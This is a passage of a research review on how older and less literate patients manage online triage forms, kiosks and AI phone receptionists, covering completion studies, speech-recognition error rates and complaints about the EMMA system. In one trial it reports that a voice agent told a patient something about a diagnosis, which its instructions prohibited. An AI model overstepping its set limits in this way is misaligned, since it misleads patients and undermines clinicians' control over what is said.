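Omaolo opened with a list of 15 checkers for different complaints, and participants found it hard to pick the right one. During the 2021 test, the home page highlighted the COVID-19 checker at the top, and some people chose it by mistake because they saw it first. Klinik Access asked for a part of the body and then showed a long set of symptom buttons. The buttons were in alphabetical order, but the layout hid this, and users thought the order was random. One participant with an intellectual disability described having to read every box to find the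 right one. Small arrows opened further lists, but people did not fully understand how they worked.

Even an obvious alphabetical order would help only patients who know the designers' name for their symptom. Doreen, searching for "tightness", would not think to look under C for "chest pain".

### Answering the questions

Klinik Access also had a box where patients could describe the problem in their own words. The questions to answer appeared inside the box as placeholder text, which vanished when the patient began to type. Participants then forgot what they were supposed to cover, so their descriptions could be incomplete. To report how long symptoms had lasted, patients had to enter a number in one field and choose a unit, such as days or weeks, from a separate set of options. Users did not see that the two belonged together.

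The participants in their seventies coped better with long passages of text than the other two groups, but had more trouble with the logic of the screens. They also had more trouble remembering to scroll down, so they could miss information further down the page. Nearly everyone confused some of the medical terms. Three people used an online translator, and some asked the researcher what a word meant.

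Participants who only partly understood a question tended to tick extra symptoms. The programs then over-triaged them, recommending more serious care, up to emergency treatment. Nurses in Sweden see the same thing in real requests. Rydell, Jakobsson and Stjernswärd (2025), in *Nurses’ experiences of text-based digital triage at primary healthcare centres in Sweden*, interviewed six nurses, and one said that everybody with a blocked nose ticks "breathing difficulties". Some of these patients also tick chest pain. The nurse then has to write back and ask about their breathing before dealing with the cold.

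Touchscreens cause additional errors. In *Implementation of a Computerized Screening Inventory*, Boudreaux, Fischer and colleagues (2016) gave 1,280 patients in an American emergency department a tablet questionnaire about pain, medical history, smoking, drinking and mood. The first version copied a paper form, with several questions on a page. Patients scrolled past questions without realising it and tapped the answer next to the one they wanted. People who did not know how to bring up the number keys could not answer questions that needed a number, such as how many days in the past year they had used drugs.

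### Checking and submitting

Some of the American patients discovered that they had tapped a wrong answer only when they reviewed a summary with a researcher at the end. Boudreaux and colleagues then added a final screen to the software that listed all the answers and let patients change them. Without such a screen, these errors go into the medical record. However, weak readers have to go through the whole list again to benefit from it.

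In Shanghai, the kiosk printed a slip for the patient to take to the triage nurse. Sometimes the paper jammed or tore, and sometimes a patient took an earlier patient's slip that was still in the printer. An assistant logged one case in which this mix-up put the wrong urgency level on a patient's record.

Patients who fill in forms at home have no nurse to hand a slip to, so they may not know that anything has gone wrong. For *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions* (2026), Archer, Kessler and colleagues interviewed 21 patients in the Bristol area. One, a woman in her seventies, filled out an online form to get a GP appointment. The website said that a reply could take up to four days, so she waited four days before realising that she had not pressed the button at the end. The practice had received nothing, and her answers were gone.

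The stated waiting time hid the failure, because a patient who hears nothing for three days can't tell whether the practice is busy or the form was lost. She had in effect abandoned the form, although she believed she had finished it. In Shanghai, patients who registered by phone received a text message once the nurse had scanned their details. A practice could send a similar text when an online form arrives, and tell patients in advance to expect it. That would not have helped someone like Vincent, who leaves his text messages for his son to check.

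### How long it takes

Savolainen and Kujala timed each participant's first attempt with each program. The averages were:

| Group | Omaolo | Klinik Access |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 75 to 79 (4 people) | 14 min 30 s | 8 min 0 s |
| Mild intellectual disability (4 people) | 14 min 54 s | 16 min 0 s |
| Finnish as a second language (5 people) | 15 min 46 s | 18 min 16 s |

An earlier study of Omaolo with 350 participants found an average completion time of 4 minutes 9 seconds. Savolainen and Kujala report that their participants took about three times as long, but part of the gap must come from the method, since thinking aloud slows people down. In *Young Adults’ Perspectives on the Use of Symptom Checkers*, 24 young adults, most of them with a degree, took 10 to 15 minutes to use other symptom checkers while thinking aloud. Compared with them, the older Finns were not slow, and on Klinik Access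 they were quick. But the older group had only four people, so one slow or fast participant could shift the average by minutes.

*Patient's Perception of Digital Symptom Assessment Technologies in Rheumatology* reports that patients at German rheumatology clinics took a median of 7 minutes to complete Ada and 8 minutes to complete Rheport, a specialist tool. The study gives no separate times for older patients, but those over 52 rated both tools less usable than younger patients did.

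Practice helps a good deal. The few Finnish participants who had time to try the same program again were generally much faster. However, patients may use a clinic's form only once or twice a year, and between visits they may forget how it works or the clinic may change it. Clinics also need to consider session limits, since a 10-minute limit would suit the average user in the larger study but cut off many of the people in the table.

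### When nearly everyone finishes

In *Usability of a Novel Mobile Health iPad App by Vulnerable Populations*, Miller, Weaver and colleagues (2017) describe mPATH, an iPad program that promotes bowel cancer screening. They designed it assuming that users would read with difficulty and have no computer experience. It asked 29 questions about health, showed a short video, and then asked at least 35 more questions. The researchers gave it to 450 patients aged 50 to 74 at six primary care practices in North Carolina. An assistant handed each patient the iPad, told them to press "start", and waited outside the room.

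All 450 patients finished, and only 31 (6.9%) needed any help. The researchers classed 305 of the patients as vulnerable because they had limited health literacy, had a household income below $20,000 or were Black. Of these, 9.5% needed help, compared with 1.4% of the rest. The vulnerable patients also took about four minutes longer on average. Most of those who needed help had forgotten to press "Next". A few had held a finger on the text long enough for the iPad to highlight it, a function the researchers later switched off.

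Belonging to the vulnerable group did not predict the need for help once the researchers adjusted for age and technology use. The odds of needing help were about 3.6 times as high for patients over 57 as for younger ones, and about four times as high for those who had not used the internet in the past month. Unfamiliarity with technology seems to have been a bigger obstacle than limited health literacy, at least in a program that reads every question aloud. The evidence for this is weak, because only 31 people needed help. The estimate for limited health literacy (odds ratio 1.33, plausible range 0.57 to 3.10) is compatible with no effect or with a threefold difference in odds.

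These patients had come early for a routine appointment and had agreed to join a trial. The researchers excluded anyone who needed an interpreter or took medication for dementia, and they measured whether patients finished and liked the program, not whether the answers were correct. The study shows that a careful design can get most patients to finish a long questionnaire, including many who rarely go online. It does not show how patients who are ill or over 74 would manage.

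### When most people do not

Patients at a Stockholm emergency department did much worse with a longer interview. Brandberg, Sundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Self-Reported Computerized Medical History Taking for Acute Chest Pain*, gave 500 stable patients with chest pain a tablet that took a full medical history in 14 parts. Patients could pause for tests or to see a doctor. Those who finished the whole interview took a median of 64 minutes.

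Only 148 of the 500 patients finished. Completion was 34% among patients under 70 (135 of 394) and 12% among those 70 and over (13 of 106). The researchers found no other significant differences between age groups, and so no evidence that completion declined steadily through middle age.

Older and younger patients also stopped for different reasons. The 259 patients under 70 who did not finish most often stopped because the hospital sent them home, and only three said they stopped because of difficulty with the tablet. Of the 93 older patients who did not finish, 26 stopped because they were tired and 13 because they had difficulty with the tablet. All of these patients had already shown research staff that they could get through the first page, so a brief check at the start does not reliably identify who will struggle later.

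Because the software asked first about the chest pain and heart disease, the interview lost less information when patients stopped early. Seventy percent of patients got far enough to give the answers doctors need from them for the HEART score, a standard estimate of a chest-pain patient's risk, and reaching that point took a median of 23 minutes. A clinic that starts its form with medication lists and family history would lose much more information when a tired patient gives up.

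Staff also struggle to get complete histories from older emergency patients. In *Medical History of Elderly Patients in the Emergency Setting* (Lindner, Slagman and colleagues, 2015), staff at a Berlin hospital interviewed 104 patients aged over 75. They could not obtain a complete basic history for a quarter of them, and only 16 patients could supply everything themselves. Interviews with those 16 took about 7 minutes. The average rose to 26 minutes when staff also had to ask relatives, and to 56 when they had to ask the GP too. A form that an 80-year-old leaves half finished may therefore contain about as much as the patient could have told a nurse, but the nurse would know what was missing and could phone a relative.

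Patients do much better at home with time to spare. Two Dutch hospitals invited 5,321 orthopaedic patients to complete an online history, and 92.7% did so, in a median of 16 minutes, according to *Completion Rate and Satisfaction With Online Computer-Assisted History Taking Questionnaires in Orthopedics*. The hospitals also sent 3,672 reminders. A clinic can send reminders before a planned appointment, but not to a patient who is asking for help with a new symptom, because it does not yet know that the patient needs one.

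### Who the studies leave out

High completion rates often depend on who was eligible to take part. In Stockholm, the researchers listed why 1,000 further patients did not join. Language problems accounted for 18%, tiredness for 16% and being unable to use a tablet for 15%. The protocol for the planned validation of Omaolo in Finnish health centres, *User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker*, excluded people who could not complete the questionnaire on their own with a mouse or tablet.

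In the American emergency department, 877 of 2,157 eligible patients declined the tablet questionnaire. Their average age was 53, compared with 47 for those who agreed. Boudreaux and colleagues improved the questionnaire several times over the year, and people who started it came to complete more of it, but the share who agreed to start did not change significantly. The share who agreed may have been lower than in normal use because staff presented the tablet as research. Of those who took part, 13% had a relative or friend fill out the questionnaire for them.

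Research on kiosks in emergency departments is also limited. *Safety and Efficacy of Digital Check-in and Triage Kiosks in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, included only five studies. *The use of kiosks to improve triage efficiency in the emergency department* (Joseph, Summerscales and colleagues, 2023) used broader criteria and included nine, six of which reported mainly positive results. In the most encouraging study, 97% of walk-in patients at a Toronto hospital used a kiosk when one was available. Staff knew of their arrival about 14 minutes sooner, but patients did not see a doctor significantly sooner.

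Other studies in the same review suggest that success depends heavily on the setting. Four Californian emergency departments installed kiosks for women with urinary infections, and three later removed them. The kiosks stood where patients were unlikely to use them, nurses were reluctant to send people to them, and the eligibility rules were narrow, excluding women over 64.

At an American children's hospital, a kiosk with spoken questions in English and Spanish collected a child's history in 96 seconds on average, compared with 127 seconds for a nurse. Most users were parents. Users with less education took longer at the kiosk, but education made almost no difference to the nurse's time. Nurses probably rephrase a question when a parent looks puzzled, so the parent's reading or schooling matters less. That difference could be larger among older patients with little schooling, but the study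 did not include them.

### What older users think afterwards

Some older people complete a symptom checker and still think it is a bad way to contact a doctor. For *Investigating the use of online symptom checkers in general practice*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, Ullah (2024) interviewed 13 older adults and asked them to think aloud while working through an invented case on a symptom checker. Afterwards, they saw more disadvantages than advantages and expected symptom checkers to harm their relationship with their doctor. The GPs Ullah interviewed were more favourable but worried about older patients' access to care.

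Other studies have found more positive attitudes. All 13 Finnish participants, including those who had struggled, said they would use the symptom checkers again. *Supporting primary care through symptom checking artificial intelligence* reports that patients' attitudes to a symptom checker in Italian general practices were not significantly linked to age or education.

The difference may come from what the researchers asked. People can be willing to use a tool again and still not want it to stand between them and their GP, and the Sheffield interviews focused on general practice and the doctor's role. Politeness may also contribute. Ullah warned that participants might try to please the researcher by sounding comfortable with technology, and told them at the start that there were no right or wrong answers. A clinic that only asks patients whether they would use the form again could easily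 miss their objections.

### Free text or set questions

Designers have to choose how much patients write. Set questions with tick-box answers save typing and ensure that the form covers red flags. One second-language speaker in the Finnish test said that clicking was easy and that reading and writing were not. But patients have to recognise their problem in someone else's words, and long lists are tiring to read. A blank box lets patients describe a symptom in their own way, but they have to know what is relevant and be able to write it.

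Patients who struggle to write may give too little information. Staff at a practice in a very deprived part of Bristol told Archer and colleagues that some patients could not read or write well and did not know how to complete the online form properly. A patient in her sixties said she disliked the forms because she found it hard to express herself in words. In Sweden, a nurse described having to drag the words out of some patients, one message at a time.

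Other patients find writing easier than talking. *Patient experiences of an online consultation system* analysed 25 interviews and 21,467 written comments from users of Patchs, an English system. Patients valued being able to explain problems in detail in free text, and those who struggled to communicate in ordinary consultations often preferred it. The comments come from people who had managed to use the system, so they probably exclude those who could not write well enough to send a request.

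*The Use of Online Consultation Systems and Patient Experience of Primary Care* (Ge, Chappell and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of the two designs. It uses 287,194 responses to the national GP Patient Survey from 2022 and groups practices by which of two online systems they used. Patients wrote a short free-text account in 170 practices and completed a longer form with mixed question types in the other 2,423. The researchers then compared practices that received many online requests with those that received few.

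Heavier use of the longer form was associated with worse patient experiences. The odds that a patient reported a good overall experience were 20% lower at high-use practices than at low-use ones, and the odds of a good experience of making an appointment were 24% lower. Patients at high-use practices were also less likely to see their preferred GP. For the short free-text form, the trends were in the opposite direction.

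This does not prove that free text is easier to complete. The free-text system also came with a single process for staff to handle requests, while practices with the longer form varied in how they organised the work, so faster replies could explain the result. Survey respondents answered about their practice in general, including some who had phoned and never seen the form, and the survey did not measure whether requests were accurate. Differences in experience between social groups were generally smaller at high-use practices with either system. But younger patients, people in deprived areas and those from ethnic minorities were among those who appeared to gain most, so the study gives little reason to expect particular benefits for older people.

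A form's length may matter as much as its format. A short box followed by a few set questions about red flags would give patients less to read than a long list and still include a question about chest pain. None of these studies compared that combination with either design alone.

### Reading aloud, single questions and pictures

In mPATH, a narrator read out every question and then the answer the patient had chosen, so patients who could not read the options well could hear whether they had tapped the right one. Each screen held one question with large buttons, and the text was at or below the reading level expected of American 11- and 12-year-olds. The narrator also explained what the "Back" and "Next" arrows did.

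The trial tested all of this together, so it cannot show how much the narration contributed. Patients used the program in a private room. In a waiting room, a kiosk that reads answers aloud would need headphones or a handset, and neither would be much use to a patient with severe hearing loss.

The evidence for putting one question on each screen is somewhat better, because Boudreaux and colleagues measured completion after each round of changes:

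| Changes to the tablet questionnaire | Average share completed |
|---|---|
| Original version, with several questions on a page | 75% |
| Larger text, stronger contrast, fewer questions on a page, no scrolling, compulsory answers | 79% |
| One question on each page, buttons instead of typed numbers, 15 fewer questions, a final review screen | 87% |
| Instructions to avoid tapping twice | 94% |

The jump to 87% cannot all be due to single questions, since the researchers shortened the questionnaire at the same time. Staff may also have become better at introducing it over the year. Completion was still lower among older patients over the whole study, though the link was weak. The researchers also added "Do not understand" and "Prefer not to answer" to every compulsory question, so confused patients don't have to guess and the clinic can see which questions people don't understand.

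One of the Finnish participants with an intellectual disability preferred Omaolo for much the same reason, because it showed one question, then one answer, then the next question. Overall, seven people preferred Omaolo and six preferred Klinik Access.

Pictures have the least supporting evidence. Patients using the Stockholm software tapped a drawing of the upper body to show where the pain was, which avoids words such as "sternum", but the researchers did not compare this with a written question. Older participants were faster with Klinik Access, the more visual of the two Finnish programs, but the other two groups were slightly slower, and its crowded screens of symptom buttons caused anxiety and confusion.

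Each of these aids can also create a new difficulty. With one question on each screen, patients have to move on after every answer, and forgetting to press "Next" was the main reason mPATH users needed help. A form that advanced automatically would avoid that, but in the American emergency department some patients tapped again while the next page was loading and skipped a question without seeing it.

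## Talking to an automated receptionist or interviewer

Patients who phone an automated system avoid the small text, hidden buttons and typing that held up many users of forms. But they have to hear the questions, and the software has to recognize their speech correctly and detect, within a second or two, whether they have finished speaking.

### What happens during a call

Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) describes a call to EMMA, the AI phone receptionist that prompted the complaints in Rotherham. EMMA answers immediately, no matter how many people are calling. It asks why the patient is calling, and the patient replies in their own words instead of choosing from a numbered menu. It then asks more questions, usually including the patient's name, date of birth and address, before staff receive the request.

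Most voice agents handle each exchange with a chain of programs. The first detects when the caller starts and stops speaking, and the second turns the speech into text. A large language model then works out what the caller wants and writes the next question, and another program reads it aloud. A mistake early in the chain affects every later step. Some newer systems go directly from speech to speech, which shortens the delay and keeps information carried by tone of voice, as Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Back to Basics*.

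**Detecting speech and pauses.** Suppose Doreen phones about the tightness in her chest, says "it started" and stops to think. If the software treats one second of silence as the end of her turn, it will transcribe only those two words and ask the next question while she is saying "this morning". The same thing happens to slow speakers, breathless callers and people searching for a word. If a television is on in the background, the software may mistake it for the caller's voice and keep waiting after the caller has finished.

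Cutting people off can also put false information in the record. Developers typically train speech-recognition models on complete sentences, and Tay and colleagues warn that a model may finish an interrupted phrase with likely words that nobody said.

Designers can make the software wait longer. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice agent that interviews patients with suspected dementia and allows up to five seconds of silence, or ten after a question that needs a long answer. Those patients could see on a laptop that the agent was still listening, but a phone caller who hears nothing for five seconds may think the line has gone dead.

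Accents and slurred speech change the sounds that transcription software has to match to words. The software can often work out an unclear word from the rest of the sentence, but not a surname or a postcode. Cellan-Jones reports in *Dear AI EMMA* that EMMA recorded a patient called Peter as "Pizza" at Gordon House, a London surgery.

When EMMA cannot recognise a word, it asks the caller to spell it, sometimes using the phonetic alphabet ("M for Mike"). Healthwatch Doncaster accepts that there is a safety reason, since a misheard medicine name could lead to the wrong drug. But few people can spell their own medicines, and callers with strong accents or names that are uncommon in English are the most likely to be asked. Someone who phoned because they cannot write well faces the same difficulty when asked to spell aloud.

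A language model can correct some transcription errors when working out a caller's request, because "chess pain" in a call to a doctor is almost certainly chest pain. It has fewer surrounding words to work with when a stroke has left the caller's speech fragmented. It can also misread a correct transcript. Breithaupt and colleagues' agent ended seven of 30 interviews because it mistook something in the conversation for a request to stop.

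**Choosing the next question.** Callers to Gordon House who said they needed medication were not asked which one, so staff had to contact them to find out. Asking too many questions at once is also a problem, because a person with poor memory might answer only the last part. One participant in the dementia study wanted the agent to break up turns that contained two or three questions. Another complained that it asked about "activities of daily living" without explaining the term.

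A caller with hearing loss may mishear a question. Someone who hears "chills" as "pills" and says yes gives a wrong answer that looks normal. Slower speech may help, and the agent can repeat a question without getting impatient, but the caller has to realise that they misheard. Several older patients told Healthwatch Doncaster they were frightened of saying the wrong thing and being cut off, which would discourage them from asking for a repeat.

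**Writing the summary.** Staff may receive a transcript, a summary or a set of answers. A fluent summary could hide odd words like "Pizza" that stand out in a transcript. The agent can read its summary back to the caller, but a long summary is hard to follow and remember. At Gordon House, Cellan-Jones watched a senior receptionist read the transcript of a call from a man in his late seventies, decide that he needed an appointment fairly soon, and ring him. Calling back gives the patient a chance to correct mistakes.

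### Measuring how often software mishears

Researchers usually report word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. If Doreen says "tightness across my chest since this morning" and the software writes "tightness across my chess since morning", it has got one of her seven words wrong and left out another, so the word error rate is 2/7, or 29%. Because added words count, the rate can go above 100%.

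Word error rate gives every word the same weight. Dropping "this" does Doreen no harm, but dropping "no" from "I have no pain in my arm" reverses the meaning and gives an error rate of only 14%. Alsayegh and Masood (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* that confusing "medicine" with "medication" counts the same as confusing "medication" with "celebration". They also scored transcripts for similarity of meaning. Those scores mostly fell as the word error rate rose, but some transcripts with many errors kept part of the meaning.

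The kind of speech also matters. Tay and colleagues tested seven widely used systems on recordings of people reading sentences and of people talking in conversation, then altered the same recordings to imitate poor conditions. The English averages were:

| Condition | Read sentences | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Landline or internet call | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Older mobile network | 5.2% | 22.9% |
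| Echoing room | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Distant microphone (4 to 16 metres) | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Overloaded microphone, as with loud speech | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Short bursts of noise between phrases | 6.7% | 87.6% |

A clinic that sees an advertised error rate below 5% should ask whether the test used read sentences, because the systems made almost five times as many errors on ordinary conversation as on read sentences. Simulating a phone line added only a few more errors. Callers who shout because they cannot hear well may get worse results, since loud speech can overload a microphone.

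The 87.6% average comes from recordings in which the researchers inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, between stretches of speech. It is probably that high because some systems invented many words to fill the gaps, so it doesn't mean that every system failed. Still, someone who keeps pausing while a kettle boils would produce a similar recording.

Very short replies also cause errors. Tay and colleagues found that the models often mistranscribed speech or invented text when an utterance had fewer than six words. Much of intake consists of replies such as "yes", "no" or "since Tuesday".

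### Older voices and impaired speech

Older age seems to make speech recognition somewhat less accurate, but the findings are inconsistent. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) summarises earlier studies, most of which found that software recognised older adults' speech less accurately than other adults' but more accurately than children's. One of those studies found no effect of age. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), the older groups generally had lower error rates than the youngest. The researchers warn against attributing this to age, because the age bands differed between sets of recordings made in different places and conditions.

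Studies also define "older" differently. Tay and colleagues' English sample of older speakers starts at age 50, and a 50-year-old may sound very different from an 85-year-old whose voice has become quiet, hoarse or shaky.

Van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025), in *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, tested speech recognition software on more relevant recordings, of older Dutch adults talking to a health chatbot. General multilingual models did better than models adapted to older Dutch speakers. That is encouraging for clinics, which will mostly buy general products, but error rates were still high on some recordings.

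Memory problems add a little to the errors that speech recognition already makes with older people. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites a study in which older people read aloud commands for a voice assistant. The word error rate was 22% for those with normal cognition and 27% for those with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that is less severe than dementia.

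Speech impairment makes a much larger difference. Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight people with dysarthria, slurred or weak speech caused by trouble controlling the muscles. Stroke and Parkinson's disease can cause it, though these speakers had cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a progressive disease of the nerves that control movement). The best services had error rates of about 1 to 2% for mild dysarthria, but every service got more than half the words wrong when it was severe.

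The sample was tiny, with only two people in the mild group. Everyone wore a head-mounted microphone, so callers on a phone would probably do worse. Services built on large language models had no advantage for the severe group, although they might have made better use of context. Telling GPT-4o to transcribe speech verbatim cut its error rate for this group from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly because it stopped switching into other languages.

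Callers' speech is unrehearsed, which makes it even harder to recognize. *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) found that errors increased with the severity of dysarthria, especially in spontaneous speech. People with Parkinson's disease often speak less clearly without a text to read, with irregular pauses and changes in volume. A supplier that tests its system only on patients reading sentences would miss these problems.

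Developers can improve recognition of impaired speech by training a model on it. Davudova and Gruia (2025), in *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice*, tested OpenAI's speech-recognition model, Whisper, on single words spoken by people who had had a stroke and by healthy older adults. The standard model did poorly. Further training on recordings from both groups cut the word error rate by 71% for the patients and 88% for the healthy speakers. A GP practice cannot expect each caller to provide recordings first, so suppliers would have to collect impaired speech from many people before launch.

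None of these studies measured Yorkshire speech. Suppliers could test it fairly easily, because most local callers have no impairment and there are many people to record.

### The evidence about EMMA

The best-documented failure is the case of a woman recovering from a stroke, reported in The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*. Her speech was fragmented and the stroke had affected her right side. She used speakerphone because she could hold the handset with only one hand, but EMMA, the automated receptionist, asked her not to. After several attempts to book an appointment, she registered with another practice in South Yorkshire. Her original surgery has since withdrawn the system.

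The request to turn off speakerphone was probably meant to reduce errors, which increase with distance from the microphone, although Tay and colleagues tested distances much greater than the length of a table. For this patient, the request made the call physically harder. A receptionist would probably have put up with the poor sound.

Healthwatch Rotherham, the local patient watchdog, found that EMMA "does not respond well to variations in speech", including regional accents and speech impediments. The watchdog's manager, Kym Gleeson, told reporters that the software had speeded up call handling overall and was a good system in that respect, but that some people did not want to give their details to an AI. Tech Times UK reports that the watchdog visited groups for older people and veterans to tell them they could opt out.

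Healthwatch Rotherham's monthly report, *You said, we did*, contains two more complaints. In the July 2026 issue, a relative wrote that an AI receptionist excluded their elderly mother because she did not know how to use it. In the August 2026 issue, a man said that when his wife, who speaks Urdu and no English, rang her GP, EMMA told her that it was available only in English, and she could not get through to a receptionist. He tried it himself and got the same answer.

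QuantumLoopAI, the company that makes EMMA, replied to the criticism in a press statement. It said that EMMA can handle a wide range of accents, supports 17 languages besides English, and transfers callers it cannot understand, and that anyone can ask for a member of staff at any time. It also said that more than 90% of callers report an improvement. Public evidence supports some of these claims better than others.

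The system may be able to speak 17 languages even if a particular practice does not offer them all. Healthwatch Doncaster says that practices control which languages the system speaks, and at one surgery it visited, nobody knew whether anyone had ever used the function. Urdu may also not be one of the 17 languages, which the company's statement does not list. Either explanation would fit the husband's account.

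The promise of a transfer has support from Gordon House, where patients learned how to force EMMA to put them through, but so many did it that the phone queues came back. The wife in Rotherham and the woman recovering from a stroke evidently did not get through so easily. A transfer that depends on the caller saying a phrase the software recognises is least reliable for the people who need it most.

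The company did not say how many people its 90% figure was based on, how it chose them or what it asked them. People who hang up in frustration may never get a survey. The figure could still be roughly right, because many callers benefit from an immediate answer. But Gordon House took 350 to 400 calls a day, and if one caller in ten saw no improvement, that would be 35 to 40 people a day at one practice.

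The evidence against EMMA consists of complaints and observations that the watchdogs collected, and several news articles repeat the same material. Landymore, for example, takes his quotations from Gleeson's BBC interview and a patient's complaint reported in The Guardian. The number of articles therefore adds little to the evidence. Healthwatch Doncaster, however, gathered its own accounts across South Yorkshire, and accents came up more often than anything else.

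Healthwatch's *AI in NHS care*, a review of public feedback from 2025, quotes a similar complaint from elsewhere in England. A person with learning difficulties and speech problems wanted to order a prescription and found that an AI system would not understand them the way a person would.

Gordon House also gave up EMMA. At first it ended the rush of 25 people ringing at exactly 8am, but later patients became frustrated and some began turning up at the surgery. The practice's checks had included a trial phone number and conversations with other large practices where EMMA had worked well, so a successful demonstration elsewhere may not show how a system will do with a practice's own patients.

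### Voice interviewers tested with older people

Voice agents have done better in studies than complaints about EMMA might suggest. In the dementia study, each patient spoke to the agent in a private room at a specialist clinic, using a laptop with separate microphones for the patient and any companion. The agent covered about 30 topics, such as memory, mood and falls. A dementia specialist who had not seen the results interviewed the patient on the same day or up to three months later.

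The researchers analysed 30 interviews with patients aged 47 to 89 (average 72). For 25 of the patients, they could compare the agent's interview with a specialist's. A neurologist and a trained colleague read both transcripts and agreed on which symptoms each patient had. The agent identified 83.5% of these symptoms and recorded none that the reviewers judged absent.

The agent also covered more of the 21 symptoms that the researchers listed as important. Specialists left out a typical symptom on the list in 30.4% of interviews, compared with 13.0% for the agent. Specialists skip topics on purpose when they already have a diagnosis in mind, so the gap partly reflects different ways of working. When a topic did come up, the agent was about as likely as a specialist to get an unclear answer.

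Patients spoke an average of 13 words per turn with a specialist and 32 to 40 with the agent, depending on how the researchers had set it up. Some said they liked not being interrupted and not having the pressure of a person waiting. The early version relied on yes-or-no questions, and the first five patients mostly gave short answers, so the researchers switched to open questions with follow-ups and left those five out of the analysis.

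Companions, usually a spouse or adult child, spoke less with the agent than with the specialist. Patients took nearly three turns for each companion turn with the agent, compared with about 1.5 with the specialist. In dementia, this could mean losing useful information, because the patient may not be aware of symptoms that a spouse has noticed.

Eleven of the 30 interviews ended early. The agent ended seven by mistake, patients stopped two after more than an hour, and staff stopped two because the specialist was ready. The researchers included incomplete interviews in the results. Only 19 patients filled in the questionnaire about the experience, so the mostly favourable ratings may leave out some of the people who liked it least.

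These conditions were also far easier than those of a phone call to a GP. The patients averaged almost 16 years of education, 18 had a companion with them, and a member of the study team stayed in the room. The agent was gathering a history for a specialist appointment that was already booked, so a patient who gave up would still see a doctor.

The second study took place in a busier setting. Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, tested a voice agent with 55 emergency department patients whose average age was 74. The agent asked five questions about what mattered to them in their care, such as what a good day looks like, and did not ask about symptoms to judge urgency. The researchers slowed its voice by 10% and let it wait longer through pauses. Conversations lasted 4.5 minutes on average.

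Forty-nine of the 55 patients finished the conversation. The software failed in four of the other six conversations. It repeated the same question in two, the sound failed in one, and in another it made a statement about a diagnosis, which its instructions prohibited. The researchers traced the failures to the way the software stored the recent conversation and corrected it. All four failures came within the first 23 conversations. The 32 that followed had none, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

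Almost all patients (95%) gave the agent the top score for respect, but only 65% gave it the top score for ease of conversation. The researchers suggest this may be because talking about the end of life is hard in itself. The study excluded people who could not speak English well or consent for themselves, and research staff ran the session at the bedside, ready to deal with technical problems. The study shows that most English-speaking patients in their seventies can manage a short spoken interview with help nearby.

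*Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) looks back on studies of older people using voice devices at home. In these studies, 26 pairs, each a person with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner, had a Google Home speaker for ten weeks. The speakers predated large language models and recognised only commands in certain forms. Participants tended to speak more loosely and conversationally, which led to errors. Care partners often took over harder tasks, such as setting reminders, so that the person with the impairment did not have to learn the commands.

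Seven pairs also tried a system that gave medication reminders and asked whether the person had taken the medicine. About 38% of the interactions came from misunderstandings, in which people repeated themselves, rephrased or asked why the reminder had come. Some asked whether the device was sure they had not already taken the tablet. The researchers first treated frequent use as a sign of success, then realised that some of the heaviest users were repeatedly trying to make the device work.

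A modern agent would probably follow loose speech much better. The team is in the early stages of a study that uses Amazon speakers connected to a large language model with older people living independently in an assisted living community. The other difficulty in the reminder study would remain, because an agent without information about a patient's pillbox or changed prescription still cannot answer the question properly.

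### Whether speech suits people who read poorly

Speech ought to help people who read poorly, since it requires no reading, and there is some evidence from older systems that it does. In the 2000s, Dean Schillinger's group in San Francisco tested weekly automated phone calls for people with diabetes at public clinics, many of whom had limited literacy or spoke little English. A recorded voice asked about their health in English, Spanish or Cantonese. Patients replied by pressing keys, and a nurse called those whose answers suggested a problem. More patients took part in the calls than in the group medical visits the researchers offered to other patients.

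Around the same time, Timothy Bickmore's group in Boston built a virtual nurse, an animated character on a screen beside the hospital bed. It spoke to patients about their instructions for going home, and they replied by touching one of a few short answers. Patients with low health literacy found it easy to use and appreciated the time it gave them, and most said they would rather get the information from it than from a doctor or nurse.

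With both systems, patients listened to a voice and answered by pressing something, as users of the mPATH tablet program did, so neither system had to understand speech. These successes support using spoken questions with people who read poorly, but they provide little evidence about whether software will understand their spoken answers. Schillinger's system was also backed by a nurse, and its patients had a known condition and expected the weekly call.

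The newer agents let patients speak freely, so they don't have to read short written answers as Bickmore's patients did. Someone like Doreen can also say "tightness" without knowing which button it belongs under. But the recent studies do not establish whether people who read poorly benefit. Breithaupt and colleagues' patients were well educated, and neither they nor Rahman and colleagues specifically recruited people who had difficulty reading.

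Healthwatch Doncaster considers the option to use other languages the biggest opportunity it found, because a patient could describe symptoms in Urdu and the doctor would receive a full account in English. At present a relative often rings instead and may get details wrong. A patient who speaks Urdu but can't read Urdu or English would gain more from this than from any translated form.

Low literacy can still cause problems during or after a call. Some practices' systems respond to certain requests by texting the caller a link, which sends a person who avoided the online form back to it. Callers who cannot write also have no easy way to note down the agent's instructions, so they may have to remember a time, a place or a list of warning signs.

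The older systems suggest a compromise in which the agent speaks every question and patients can answer yes or no by voice or by pressing a key. A patient with a strong accent could then answer the questions about red flags without depending on speech recognition. However, a caller with only one working hand would have to take the phone away from her ear to press a key, and could miss the start of the next question unless the agent waited.

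## Turning an incomplete account into a decision about urgency

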